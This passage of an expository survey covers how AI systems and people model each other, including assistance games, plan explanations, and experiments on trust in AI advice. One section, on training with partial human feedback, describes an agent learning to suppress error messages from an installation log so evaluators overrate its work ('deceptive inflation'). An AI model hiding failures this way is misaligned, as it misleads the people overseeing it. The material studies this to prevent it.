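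More evidence would eventually correct the overconfident robot, as long as she picks the fitting ingredient more than half the time. The danger is in acting after only a few choices. The calculation also assumes that each choice is independent evidence. If she took the carrots, onions and celery because a recipe card for soup was lying on top of the pile, the three choices are close to one piece of evidence, and the robot repeats the surveyor's mistake by counting them separately.

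### Assistance games

In the kitchen calculation, the cook acts as if the robot weren't there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argued that this is the wrong way to model someone who knows that a machine is learning from her. The paper proposed a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, determined by preferences that only the person knows. Both partners observe the state of the world and each other's actions. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody has to program these aims separately.

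In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, which would be worth 1.00. A robot that expects people to act this way infers only that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she has no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

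The robot's assumption about her was accurate until she had a reason to act differently. When both partners play optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, and the robot interprets her choice accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from the behaviour that learning systems usually assume. Their simulations supported this, as simulated people who chose demonstrations to be informative taught a robot more than simulated experts who simply did the task well.

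Doing nothing can also convey information. In a cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person's best move is sometimes to wait, because taking any ingredient is likely to confuse the robot. Waiting would be pointless if she were cooking alone, so a robot that modeled her as a solitary cook would misread it.

It is less clear whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that in games where both sides want the same outcome, a robot that might be wrong about whether a person is teaching is safer taking her actions literally. Their experiments with human data supported this. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) reports a similar finding about the kind of feedback a person chooses, such as a correction or a demonstration. A robot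 made serious mistakes when it wrongly treated this choice as a deliberate signal.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue for assuming that the person chooses actions to inform the robot, which Milli and Dragan found risky. They identify a class of assistance games that a robot can solve in a single step if the person does this and the robot interprets her actions accordingly. When two actions do the job equally well, a robot that considers only how well they do it learns nothing from her choice between them. A person who knows this can use the choice as a signal, and the method depends on her doing so.

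The best strategies in the 2016 paper also require more coordination than real partners have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated them as if the person and the robot could agree on a plan before the person learned her own preferences, and they acknowledged that this is infeasible in reality. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values can't be measured on a common scale. An assistance game assumes that some set of numerical preferences describes the person, even if it is uncertain which one. This assumption hardly matters when someone is choosing between soup and salad, but it may matter a great deal when a patient is choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one.

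### Wrong models of how people choose

Most systems of this kind use a rule called Boltzmann rationality, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and big mistakes are rarer than small ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β is the person's reliability. For two actions whose values differ by 1, a β of about 2.2 gives the 90% in the kitchen example, and a β of about 0.4 gives the 60%.

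If β is the only thing the AI gets wrong, the damage may be limited. Choices under this rule depend on β multiplied by the person's reward, so according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wrong β has the same effect as rescaling the reward. With enough data, a robot that assumed a β of 2.2 when the truth was 0.4 would conclude that the cook cared less than a fifth as much about everything as she really did. It would still rank her preferences correctly, but it would give them too little weight against something measured separately, such as the price of the ingredients.

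Assuming that people are perfect also causes problems. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how reliable a robot expected a simulated teacher to be, the robot did best when it expected intermediate reliability. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. When it expected perfection, many different preferences led to the same perfect route, so the teacher could not show which one she held.

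Systematic errors are harder to deal with. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a short-sighted person in a grid world who takes a small nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. Software that models her as Boltzmann-rational infers that she doesn't value the distant reward much more than the near one. Further observations of the same choice strengthen this conclusion. In the simulations, using the wrong model of the person's irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

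*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two seemingly conflicting results about how accurate an AI's model of a person must be for the AI to infer that person's preferences. In any task with continuous actions, such as steering, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences the AI gets badly wrong, with a squared error that can be more than half the largest possible. But this hypothetical person behaves oddly at exactly the points where the AI happened to collect data. Under a condition that rules out such people, the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most a constant times the average gap between the model and the person's real behaviour.

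The condition roughly means that making an option more attractive never makes someone less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers chocolate to vanilla and won't switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. They found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but in their tests, which included data from real people, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred preferences. So improving a roughly correct model of people is usually worthwhile. But the guarantee covers the AI's estimate of what the person wants, not its later actions, and Hong and colleagues point out that a small error about preferences can lead to a large loss in some environments.

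Designers have at least two ways to improve the model. One is to measure the person's reliability before relying on it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a procedure that asks for a person's feedback on four tasks with known goals, five times each, and uses the answers to estimate β. The other is to replace the Boltzmann rationality rule. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) presents a model in which people can be consistently wrong in their own way, and the AI adapts to each person over a short session. It predicted people's behaviour better than Boltzmann rationality did. A model that can't explain what people do when their goal is known can't be used to infer the goal from their behaviour. Later experiments, covered below, trained agents on what people believe as well as on what they do.

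### Correcting the person's model of the plan

An AI system can also use its model of a person to choose what to tell her. Imagine a hospital robot carrying medicine to a ward. It can take the east corridor in two minutes, the courtyard in three or the west corridor in four. A nurse sees the robot set off down the west corridor and wonders if it has broken down. She doesn't know that a broken bed is blocking the east corridor. She also believes that the courtyard door is locked, but it is open and the path behind it has flooded.

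The robot only needs to tell her that a bed is blocking the east corridor. With that information, the west corridor is the quickest route she knows of, and the robot's plan makes sense to her. She doesn't have time to read the robot's whole map, and a description of the west corridor route wouldn't explain why the robot avoided the east one.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this idea into a search problem they call model reconciliation. The robot has its own model of the task and a copy of the person's model. Its plan is optimal in its own model but not in the person's. The explanation is the smallest set of changes to the person's model that makes the plan optimal there too. The software searches for it by starting from the person's model and changing one fact at a time to match the robot's. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*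 (2024) clarifies that the model being corrected is the person's idea of the robot's own model, so the robot's copy of it is a second-order model.

The paper's example is Fetch, a real robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its body before moving. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block and drive off. The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. This leaves out that the robot also has to crouch and that tucking the arm makes it do so, but she doesn't need either fact to understand the plan.

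A short explanation can leave some false beliefs uncorrected, and these can cause trouble later. Suppose the nurse hears, correctly, that the courtyard door is open after all. The west corridor then looks like a mistake again, because she still doesn't know about the flood. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter kind of explanation that no further true fact can undo. In the hospital, it would mention both the bed and the flood. This explanation takes longer to hear, and the extra sentence doesn't help a nurse who never thinks about the courtyard.

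Instead of explaining its plan, a robot can choose one that the person already expects, even if it is less efficient. This can be worthwhile when the expected route is only slightly slower, but it doesn't work when a broken bed blocks that route.

The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions, that the robot has an accurate copy of the person's model and that the person plans as well as the robot does. Chakraborti and colleagues say that a real robot would have to learn the person's model, but they set that problem aside to focus on finding explanations. If the robot wrongly believes that the nurse knows about the bed, its search will leave out the one fact she needs. If she can't compare three routes in her head, a technically complete explanation may still confuse her.

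Several explanations can also tie for shortest, and the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical follow-up to the earlier paper of the same main title, notes that even with a model of the user, it is hard to account for her preferences and cognitive limits.

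An explanation can also succeed even when the plan is bad, because the method moves the person's model towards the robot's. If a porter took the bed away ten minutes ago and the robot's map is out of date, the explanation will persuade the nurse of something false. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a conversation in which she corrects the robot instead, but their search doesn't produce one.

### Training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened

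Many AI systems learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two attempts at a task and training makes the preferred kind of behaviour more likely. The standard mathematics assumes that the evaluators saw everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when evaluators see only part of it.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software while the evaluator reads a log. A failed installation normally produces an error message in the log, but the agent can add a short instruction to its command that keeps errors out. When the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

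A made-up example shows how training can reward hiding errors. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user finds out later, and not trying is worth 0. An agent that shows its errors averages 1, and one that hides them averages 0.5. But suppose the evaluator thinks an empty log means a hidden failure only 20% of the time, and otherwise means the agent didn't try. She then values an empty log at −1, compared with −4 for an error message. By her scoring, hiding errors averages 2.5 and showing them still averages 1, so training favours hiding. Showing errors would score better only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

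Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than she otherwise would and scores better as a result. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive. It learns to hide its failures because the evaluator's partner model is too generous about empty logs and the training process's model of her is wrong about what she saw.

An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log. The evaluator dislikes long logs, but if she suspects that a missing message means the agent did nothing, training will still favour an agent that produces them to avoid being underestimated.

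Lang and colleagues' main theorem applies when events fully determine what the evaluator sees. If training then favours behaviour that isn't truly the best, and doesn't favour the behaviour that is, the favoured behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem doesn't show how often training goes wrong in practice. It also assumes that the evaluator is otherwise a sensible judge who compares attempts by their expected value, with some random error. Lang and colleagues regard this assumption as optimistic, because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

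One remedy is to give the training process an accurate model of what the evaluator saw and what she concluded from it. In simulations of the installation examples, ordinary training failed in all four cases. Training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best behaviour in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that if her feedback contains enough information to identify what she values, small errors in the model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

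Often, however, the evaluator's feedback doesn't contain enough information to determine how she values each outcome. A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so her choices reveal only the average value she places on the two possibilities. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely and the average is 6. She might value each at 6, or she might value the honest success at −8 and the other at 20. Her feedback would be the same either way, but a training process that settled on the second pair of values would teach the agent to hide errors even though its model of her was perfect. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. She would need to see more of what the agent did, or to ask it and get a truthful answer.

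The evaluator could also solve the problem with an accurate partner model. If she knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, her judgements would be right on average even if she saw nothing. In the main analysis, though, she interprets an empty log the same way however often the agent hides its errors. A real evaluator might learn to interpret it differently. If every empty log hid a failure and she knew it, hiding errors would appear to earn 0.5 and showing them 1, so training would start to favour honesty. But to learn this, she would have to find out about the failures that the agent kept out of the log.

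## Experiments on people's models of AI systems

Formal models assume that people hold particular false beliefs about an AI system. Experiments can show which beliefs people actually hold, how experience changes them, and whether people with more accurate beliefs make better decisions. These experiments require a task in which a person's beliefs affect something researchers can record.

### Ways to measure a person's model

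One method is to ask people to predict what the system will do. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) used this method with Vicki, a program that answered questions about photographs. In one task, online workers saw a photograph and a question and guessed whether Vicki would answer correctly. The researchers hid Vicki's answer, because workers could otherwise have checked it against the photograph without knowing anything about Vicki. In a harder task, workers guessed the exact answer from the thousand that Vicki could give. A worker might know that Vicki is bad at counting, but to predict its exact answer she also needs to know that it tends to answer "2" when a question begins with "how many".

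Vicki got about 62% of the questions right on a standard test, compared with 83% for people, and many of its mistakes followed patterns. For example, it often answered that a banana was yellow whatever the photograph showed. Workers were better at predicting both its failures and its answers after studying 50 examples of its behaviour. Showing them its confidence, or which parts of the photograph it had weighted most, did not help. Vicki is far weaker than current systems, but researchers can use both prediction tasks with any system whose answers they can record.

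Researchers can also infer a person's beliefs from which recommendations she accepts. If a doctor accepts an AI system's advice about large tumours and overrides it about small ones, she probably thinks its error boundary lies between them. But her choices also depend on how harmful a mistake would be. A doctor who thinks the system is right 90% of the time might accept its advice about a follow-up appointment and reject its advice about surgery. An experimenter therefore has to know or fix the stakes to infer beliefs from choices.

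A third approach comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions on a test. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) adapted the theory to estimate perceived ability and perceived difficulty. Suppose a woman expects to get 6 out of 12 questions right and expects an AI system to get 9. She gives herself even odds on each question and the AI odds of 3 to 1. If she thinks the questions are equally hard for both, she rates the AI's ability higher than her own by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. With predictions for many sets of questions, researchers can also test whether she thinks the AI has one general ability or is better at some subjects than others.

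In one experiment, 203 American online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system, and they earned a bonus for accurate estimates of the other's score. A third of the workers never learned the true scores, so their estimates reflect their initial expectations. On average, they expected other people to score 0.8 points higher than themselves and the AI to score 3.0 points higher. Workers also expected the AI's performance to vary less from one type of problem to another, which would give them little reason to look for an error boundary.

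The other workers saw the true scores after every set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Kelly and colleagues had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate in each subject as the people the workers were rating. Feedback removed most of the difference in ratings, but by the end workers still rated the high-accuracy AI about 0.6 points above the high-accuracy people.

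The estimates people make between tasks may not match what they believe during one. Endsley measures situation awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking participants what is happening and what will happen next. In a driving simulator, the answers would distinguish a driver who hasn't noticed a truck ahead from one who expects the car to brake for it. But questions about the truck may prompt either driver to watch for trucks during the rest of the session.

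### Learning where an AI system goes wrong

The best-known experiments on error boundaries used a game about a factory. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired 25 online workers for each version of the game. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line, and an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to classify each one as defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button.

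The researchers generated the rule for defective objects at random, so workers couldn't use their own knowledge to judge an object and could only make money by learning when to trust Marvin. If a worker believes Marvin is right about an object with probability *p*, they can expect to earn an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents by accepting. This is positive only when *p* is above 80%.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. If objects are large or small, red or blue, and circles or squares, and all eight combinations are equally common, Marvin is right 75% of the time. The table shows what a worker would earn with different beliefs about Marvin's mistakes.

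| What the worker believes | What she accepts | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin is wrong about small circles | Everything except small circles | 3 cents |
| Marvin is wrong about all small objects | Large objects | 2 cents |
| Marvin is wrong only about small red circles | Everything except small red circles | 1 cent |
| Marvin is always right | Everything | −1 cent |

A worker who knew only that Marvin was right 75% of the time should never accept its advice, because 75% is below the threshold, and she would earn nothing in this game. If she also knew its error boundary, she would earn 3 cents an object.

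Bansal and colleagues call a belief about when the AI errs over-generalised if it includes cases that the AI gets right, and over-fitted if it leaves out cases that the AI gets wrong. With these payoffs, the over-fitted belief about small red circles does more damage than the over-generalised one about small objects, because a wrong acceptance loses 16 cents while a needless check gives up only 4.

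One worker's record shows how such a belief can develop. After accepting a wrong recommendation about a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles, and made several mistakes before she began to override those too. Later she accepted another recommendation about a small red circle and lost money again. After that, she acted as if colour was irrelevant and made the best choice every time. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. The researchers inferred her beliefs from her choices, so some apparent changes in her theory could have been slips or guesses.

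On average, workers also came closer to the best possible score as they played. But the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which left about 19 in each version. This could also have excluded people who tried hard but never worked out the pattern, so the results may overstate how easily people learn.

### Simple, complex and noisy error boundaries

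Teams scored higher when Marvin's error boundary was simple to describe, such as "red squares", than when it joined two descriptions, such as "red squares and small circles". Bansal and colleagues gave different workers equivalent boundaries, such as red squares for one and blue circles for another, in case some colours or shapes were easier to notice. Scores also generally fell as objects gained more visible features, because workers had more possible patterns to rule out.

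A boundary can also be clean or noisy. With a clean boundary, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted the description and right about all others. In two noisier versions, it was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted but still right about all those that didn't. In the noisiest version, it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't.

A worker who knew the description should have played the same way in all four versions. Even in the noisiest version, Marvin was right about 85% of the objects that didn't fit, just above the 80% needed to justify accepting. But accepting one of these objects earned an average of 1 cent in that version, compared with 4 cents in the clean one.

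The share of workers making the best choice rose steadily over the game when Marvin made mistakes on only one side of the boundary, but stayed close to half when it made mistakes on both sides. Noise alone can't explain such a low share, because a worker who knew the description would have been right in about 85% of rounds even if the researchers had scored her on Marvin's actual mistakes. An unexpected mistake, such as one about a large square, may have looked to a worker like evidence of another pattern or made her doubt the one she had found.

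An AI system's mistakes can also look random to someone who can't see what they depend on. Suppose a hospital's software fails for patients with an unusual trend in their blood tests, and the doctor sees only their age and blood pressure. Two patients who look the same to her may then get recommendations of very different quality. She may have information that the software lacks, such as whether a patient takes his medication, but this won't help her predict its mistakes.

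These results give designers a reason to accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for more predictable mistakes. For example, the version of Marvin that failed only on small circles was right 75% of the time. If another version were right 85% of the time but made its mistakes at random, a worker could do no better than accept all its answers, which would earn her 1 cent per object. With the less accurate version, she could earn 3 cents per object.

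The game was much simpler than real work. Workers had no expertise of their own, and they learned the result of each decision immediately, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether an AI system's recommendation was right, or never find out. There are also few comparable studies. *Beyond Accuracy* dates from 2019, and *Navigating AI Errors*, a 2026 conference paper on the same question, notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI mistakes affect teams.

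### When a better AI system makes the team worse

A person's model can also become wrong when the AI system changes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that replacing a system with a more accurate version can lower the team's performance if the new version makes mistakes where users had learned to trust the old one.

The payoffs in the factory game show how this can happen. Suppose a worker earning 3 cents an object has learned that Marvin is wrong about small circles. One possible update fixes Marvin's mistakes about small red circles, leaving it wrong only about small blue ones. Another fixes its mistakes about all small circles but introduces mistakes about large blue squares. Both updates raise Marvin's accuracy from 75% to 87.5%.

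If the worker keeps playing as before, she still earns 3 cents an object after the update that leaves Marvin wrong only about small blue circles. She could earn 3.5 cents if she discovered that she can now trust Marvin's advice about small red circles. After the update that introduces mistakes about large blue squares, she keeps overriding good advice about small circles and accepts bad advice about the squares, so her earnings fall to half a cent an object. A newcomer who accepted all of Marvin's advice would earn 1.5 cents, three times as much.

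The researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In this example, the update that still makes mistakes only on small blue circles scores 100%, and the one that introduces new mistakes scores 83%. Developers could calculate this figure before releasing an update if they kept a test set and the old version's answers.

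On data from three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. The researchers proposed adding a training penalty for new mistakes, meaning mistakes on cases that the old version got right. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but may reduce the gain in accuracy, and developers can choose the balance. The penalty helps only if users learned where the old version was reliable. Users who had accepted all of the old version's recommendations would be better off with whichever version was more accurate.

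### Understanding how an AI system works

*From Use to Oversight* found a case in which people who understood an AI system better supervised it less well. In the experiment, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Beforehand, they read different descriptions of the assistant, one of which aimed to give readers a structural model, or an idea of how the system works inside. Those readers understood the assistant better and rated it as more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

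The study is small, but its result makes sense if knowing how a system works is different from knowing when it fails. A writer can know that the assistant predicts likely words and still not expect it to get a verb wrong. If the explanation also makes the assistant seem more competent, she may check its suggestions less carefully. A list of the assistant's usual mistakes might have been more useful for the letter than an explanation of how it works.

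Drivers can also fail to act on what they have been told about a system's limits. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably until it failed to respond to a stationary vehicle or a large garbage bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers explicitly told some drivers about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the obstacle while looking at it.

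This resembles the case of the driver who watches a broken-down truck and waits for her car to brake. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers supervising a car need to understand that they have to act, as well as look at the road. The experiments show that attentive drivers can crash because they expect the car to respond, though the crash rate may differ on public roads, partly because people on a test track may assume that researchers will keep them safe.

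Experts who have information that the AI lacks can still combine it badly with the AI's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history made their diagnoses more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not consistently improve accuracy.

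The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two, the correlation neglect described in the previous section. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that unless radiologists corrected these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI's prediction. That conclusion depends on how accurate the radiologists and the AI are, so it could change with a different AI system.

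### Confidence in a language model's answers

Language models make error boundaries harder to learn because people can ask them about almost anything. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with language models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

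The study also tested how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a separate skill from estimating overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a user is 90% confident in every answer. Telling her the true figure would correct her overconfidence, but if she then became 70% confident in every answer, she still wouldn't know which ones to check. With payoffs like those in the factory game, she would go from accepting every answer to accepting none. To benefit from the model, she has to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

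The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did. A user therefore lacks information that the system has, though she may have knowledge of the subject that the system lacks.

### Taking the AI's perspective

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, asked what makes some people better than others at working with AI. They used data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems both alone and with a language model, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, the same two models as in the ChatBench data discussed earlier. Help from GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points, and help from the much weaker Llama raised it by 23.

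The researchers used item response theory to separately estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone and with AI. A model that allowed the two abilities to differ predicted the data better than a model that treated them as one. People who did well alone still tended to get the highest scores with AI, but those who did less well alone gained the most.

Perspective-taking, the ability to work out what someone else knows and adapt to it, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. For example, someone who realises that a chatbot can't see the diagram in front of her will describe it before asking her question. Changes in a person's perspective-taking during the session were also related to the quality of the AI's responses.

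Perspective-taking did not predict how well people did alone, as it should have if it simply reflected general intelligence or effort. But the researchers did not assign people to take the AI's perspective, so the finding is correlational. People who are good at perspective-taking might also write more clearly or have used chatbots more. An experiment that taught perspective-taking to a random half of the participants would provide better evidence that it causes the improvement.

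A later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), uses the same data to argue that the person and the AI produce something together that neither has alone. People did better with the AI's help than without it even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, and the paper offers this as evidence that they were not just copying its answers. People also went from a wrong answer alone to a right one with the AI on 31–38% of the hardest questions, compared with 17–19% of the easiest.

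These results suggest that people were doing more than copying. But people who return to a question they have already answered get a second chance to think about it, which could account for part of the improvement on questions the AI could not solve. Riedl and Rosas also report that access to AI provided no benefit to people whose perspective-taking was zero. The estimate is close to zero, but its uncertainty range runs from −0.84 to 0.70. The data are therefore consistent with harm, or with a benefit nearly as large as the 0.80 improvement they estimated on questions the AI could not solve.

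There was no sign that the AI adapted to its users the way they adapted to it. In this setting, better teamwork depended on the person's model of the AI.

### Outperforming both the person and the AI

A team can improve on the person without improving on the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse the difference by recording whether the person's initial judgement, the AI's recommendation and the final decision are each right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns.

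Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each assess 100 scans. They are both right about 70 and both wrong about 5. She alone is right about 10, and the AI alone is right about 15, so she scores 80 and the AI scores 85. When they agree, she keeps their shared answer, so the team's result depends on the 25 scans they disagree on.

Say she keeps her answer in 6 of the 10 cases where only she is right, and switches to the AI's in 8 of the 15 cases where only the AI is right. The team then gets 70 + 6 + 8 = 84 scans right. That is more than the 80 she gets alone, because the AI's advice corrects 8 of her mistakes and misleads her 4 times. But it is fewer than the 85 the AI gets alone, because she corrects 6 of its mistakes and rejects its advice 7 times when it is right.

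To outperform the AI, she has to correct its mistakes more times than she rejects its right answers, and to outperform herself working alone, she has to accept its corrections more times than she abandons her own right answers. She can do both only if she can tell, at least sometimes, which of them is wrong. If she kept her answer in 8 of the 10 cases where only she was right and switched in 10 of the 15 where only the AI was right, the team would score 88.

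Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI system that is much more accurate than they are. They also found that a team can outperform both the person and the AI even when the person sometimes follows bad advice, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes. A radiologist has few chances to correct an AI system that makes the same mistakes she does, however well she understands it.

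Results like the radiologist's 84 are typical of published experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explaining the AI's answers or showing its confidence did not reliably change the outcome.

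The experiments were designed to compare people working with AI to people working alone. But comparisons between kinds of study are correlational, because studies in which people outperform the AI may also differ in task, participants or incentives. An average over 74 papers also combines AI systems and tasks that have little in common, from classifying images to writing code, so it can't predict how well a particular team will do.

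In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and argued that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study lasted one session, had 30 trials and no practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such outcome feedback. Without it, a worker in the factory game could have played for hours and not learned anything about small circles.

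The table shows their estimates, in standard deviations, of how much better or worse the team did than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under their statistical model.

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
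| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations were associated with worse performance when people had no feedback and better performance when they did. People who never learn the right answer can't tell whether convincing explanations indicate good recommendations. With feedback, they might notice that the AI tends to be wrong when its explanations mention a certain feature, and use that pattern to decide when to override it. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

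The evidence for losses without feedback is stronger than the evidence for gains with it. The estimated gain is based on 24 results and the estimated loss on 148, and the interval for the gain includes zero. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is correlational, because none of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies one at a time, but researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn.

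Three of the studies had trial-by-trial data, so Berger and colleagues could look for learning within a session. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI system only when they had informative signals to learn from. Most studies report only an average over all trials, which combines people's early guesses with whatever they had learned by the end.

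## Experiments on AI systems that model their human partners

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to learn about an AI system that learned nothing about them. Other researchers have built systems that model their human partners. They judge these systems by how well the systems predict a person's actions, how they score on tests adapted from child psychology, and whether they improve the team's performance. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

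### Predicting what a person will do

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, recorded 190 online workers as they moved around a grid of 64 squares alongside an AI partner. The researchers told each worker which goal to head for, then tested whether software could predict each move (up, down, left, right or stay). Software built on the assumption that people take the shortest route predicted about 45% of moves correctly. A neural network trained on other workers' moves predicted 79% correctly. Some of the gap may arise because a grid often has several equally short routes and a person can take only one.

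An AI partner usually doesn't know the person's goal. In a later experiment where workers chose their own goals, the network was 61% accurate when it assumed a goal at random, and 73% accurate when the software also modelled what the worker had inferred about the AI's goal.

A model can be less useful than its accuracy suggests. A person walking right will usually keep walking right, so software can predict most of her moves without predicting her turns. In a narrow corridor, her partner needs to know when she will turn.

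### False-belief tests

In the best-known false-belief test, a child hears a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. The child passes by saying that Sally will look in the basket. Researchers have turned stories like this into multiple-choice tests for language models.

Yin and colleagues, who object to crediting AI systems with theory of mind, also argue that these scores are weak evidence of how well a model would work in a team. The test gives a model a finished story about other people, whereas a teammate has to work out what its partner believes while both are acting. A model may also pass by reproducing patterns from its training text. Most tests are also narrow. In a review that Yin and colleagues cite, 75.5% of the measures covered only beliefs, not emotions, desires or intentions.

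Yin and colleagues also cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4 answered about 90% of the theory-of-mind questions correctly, but only about 50% of the questions about what someone would do and 15% of those that asked it to judge the behaviour. Newer models may do better. But a teammate needs to predict behaviour, and a high score on questions about beliefs did not guarantee that GPT-4 could. Yin and colleagues want researchers to study instead how an AI system changes people's behaviour during joint work. Their paper argues for this approach but reports no experiment of its own.

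Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* They took four methods that raise language models' scores on theory of mind tests and applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Two methods change the prompt, for example by telling the model to take the user's perspective, and two retrain the model. The models then helped users simulated by software with exam questions, programming and document editing.

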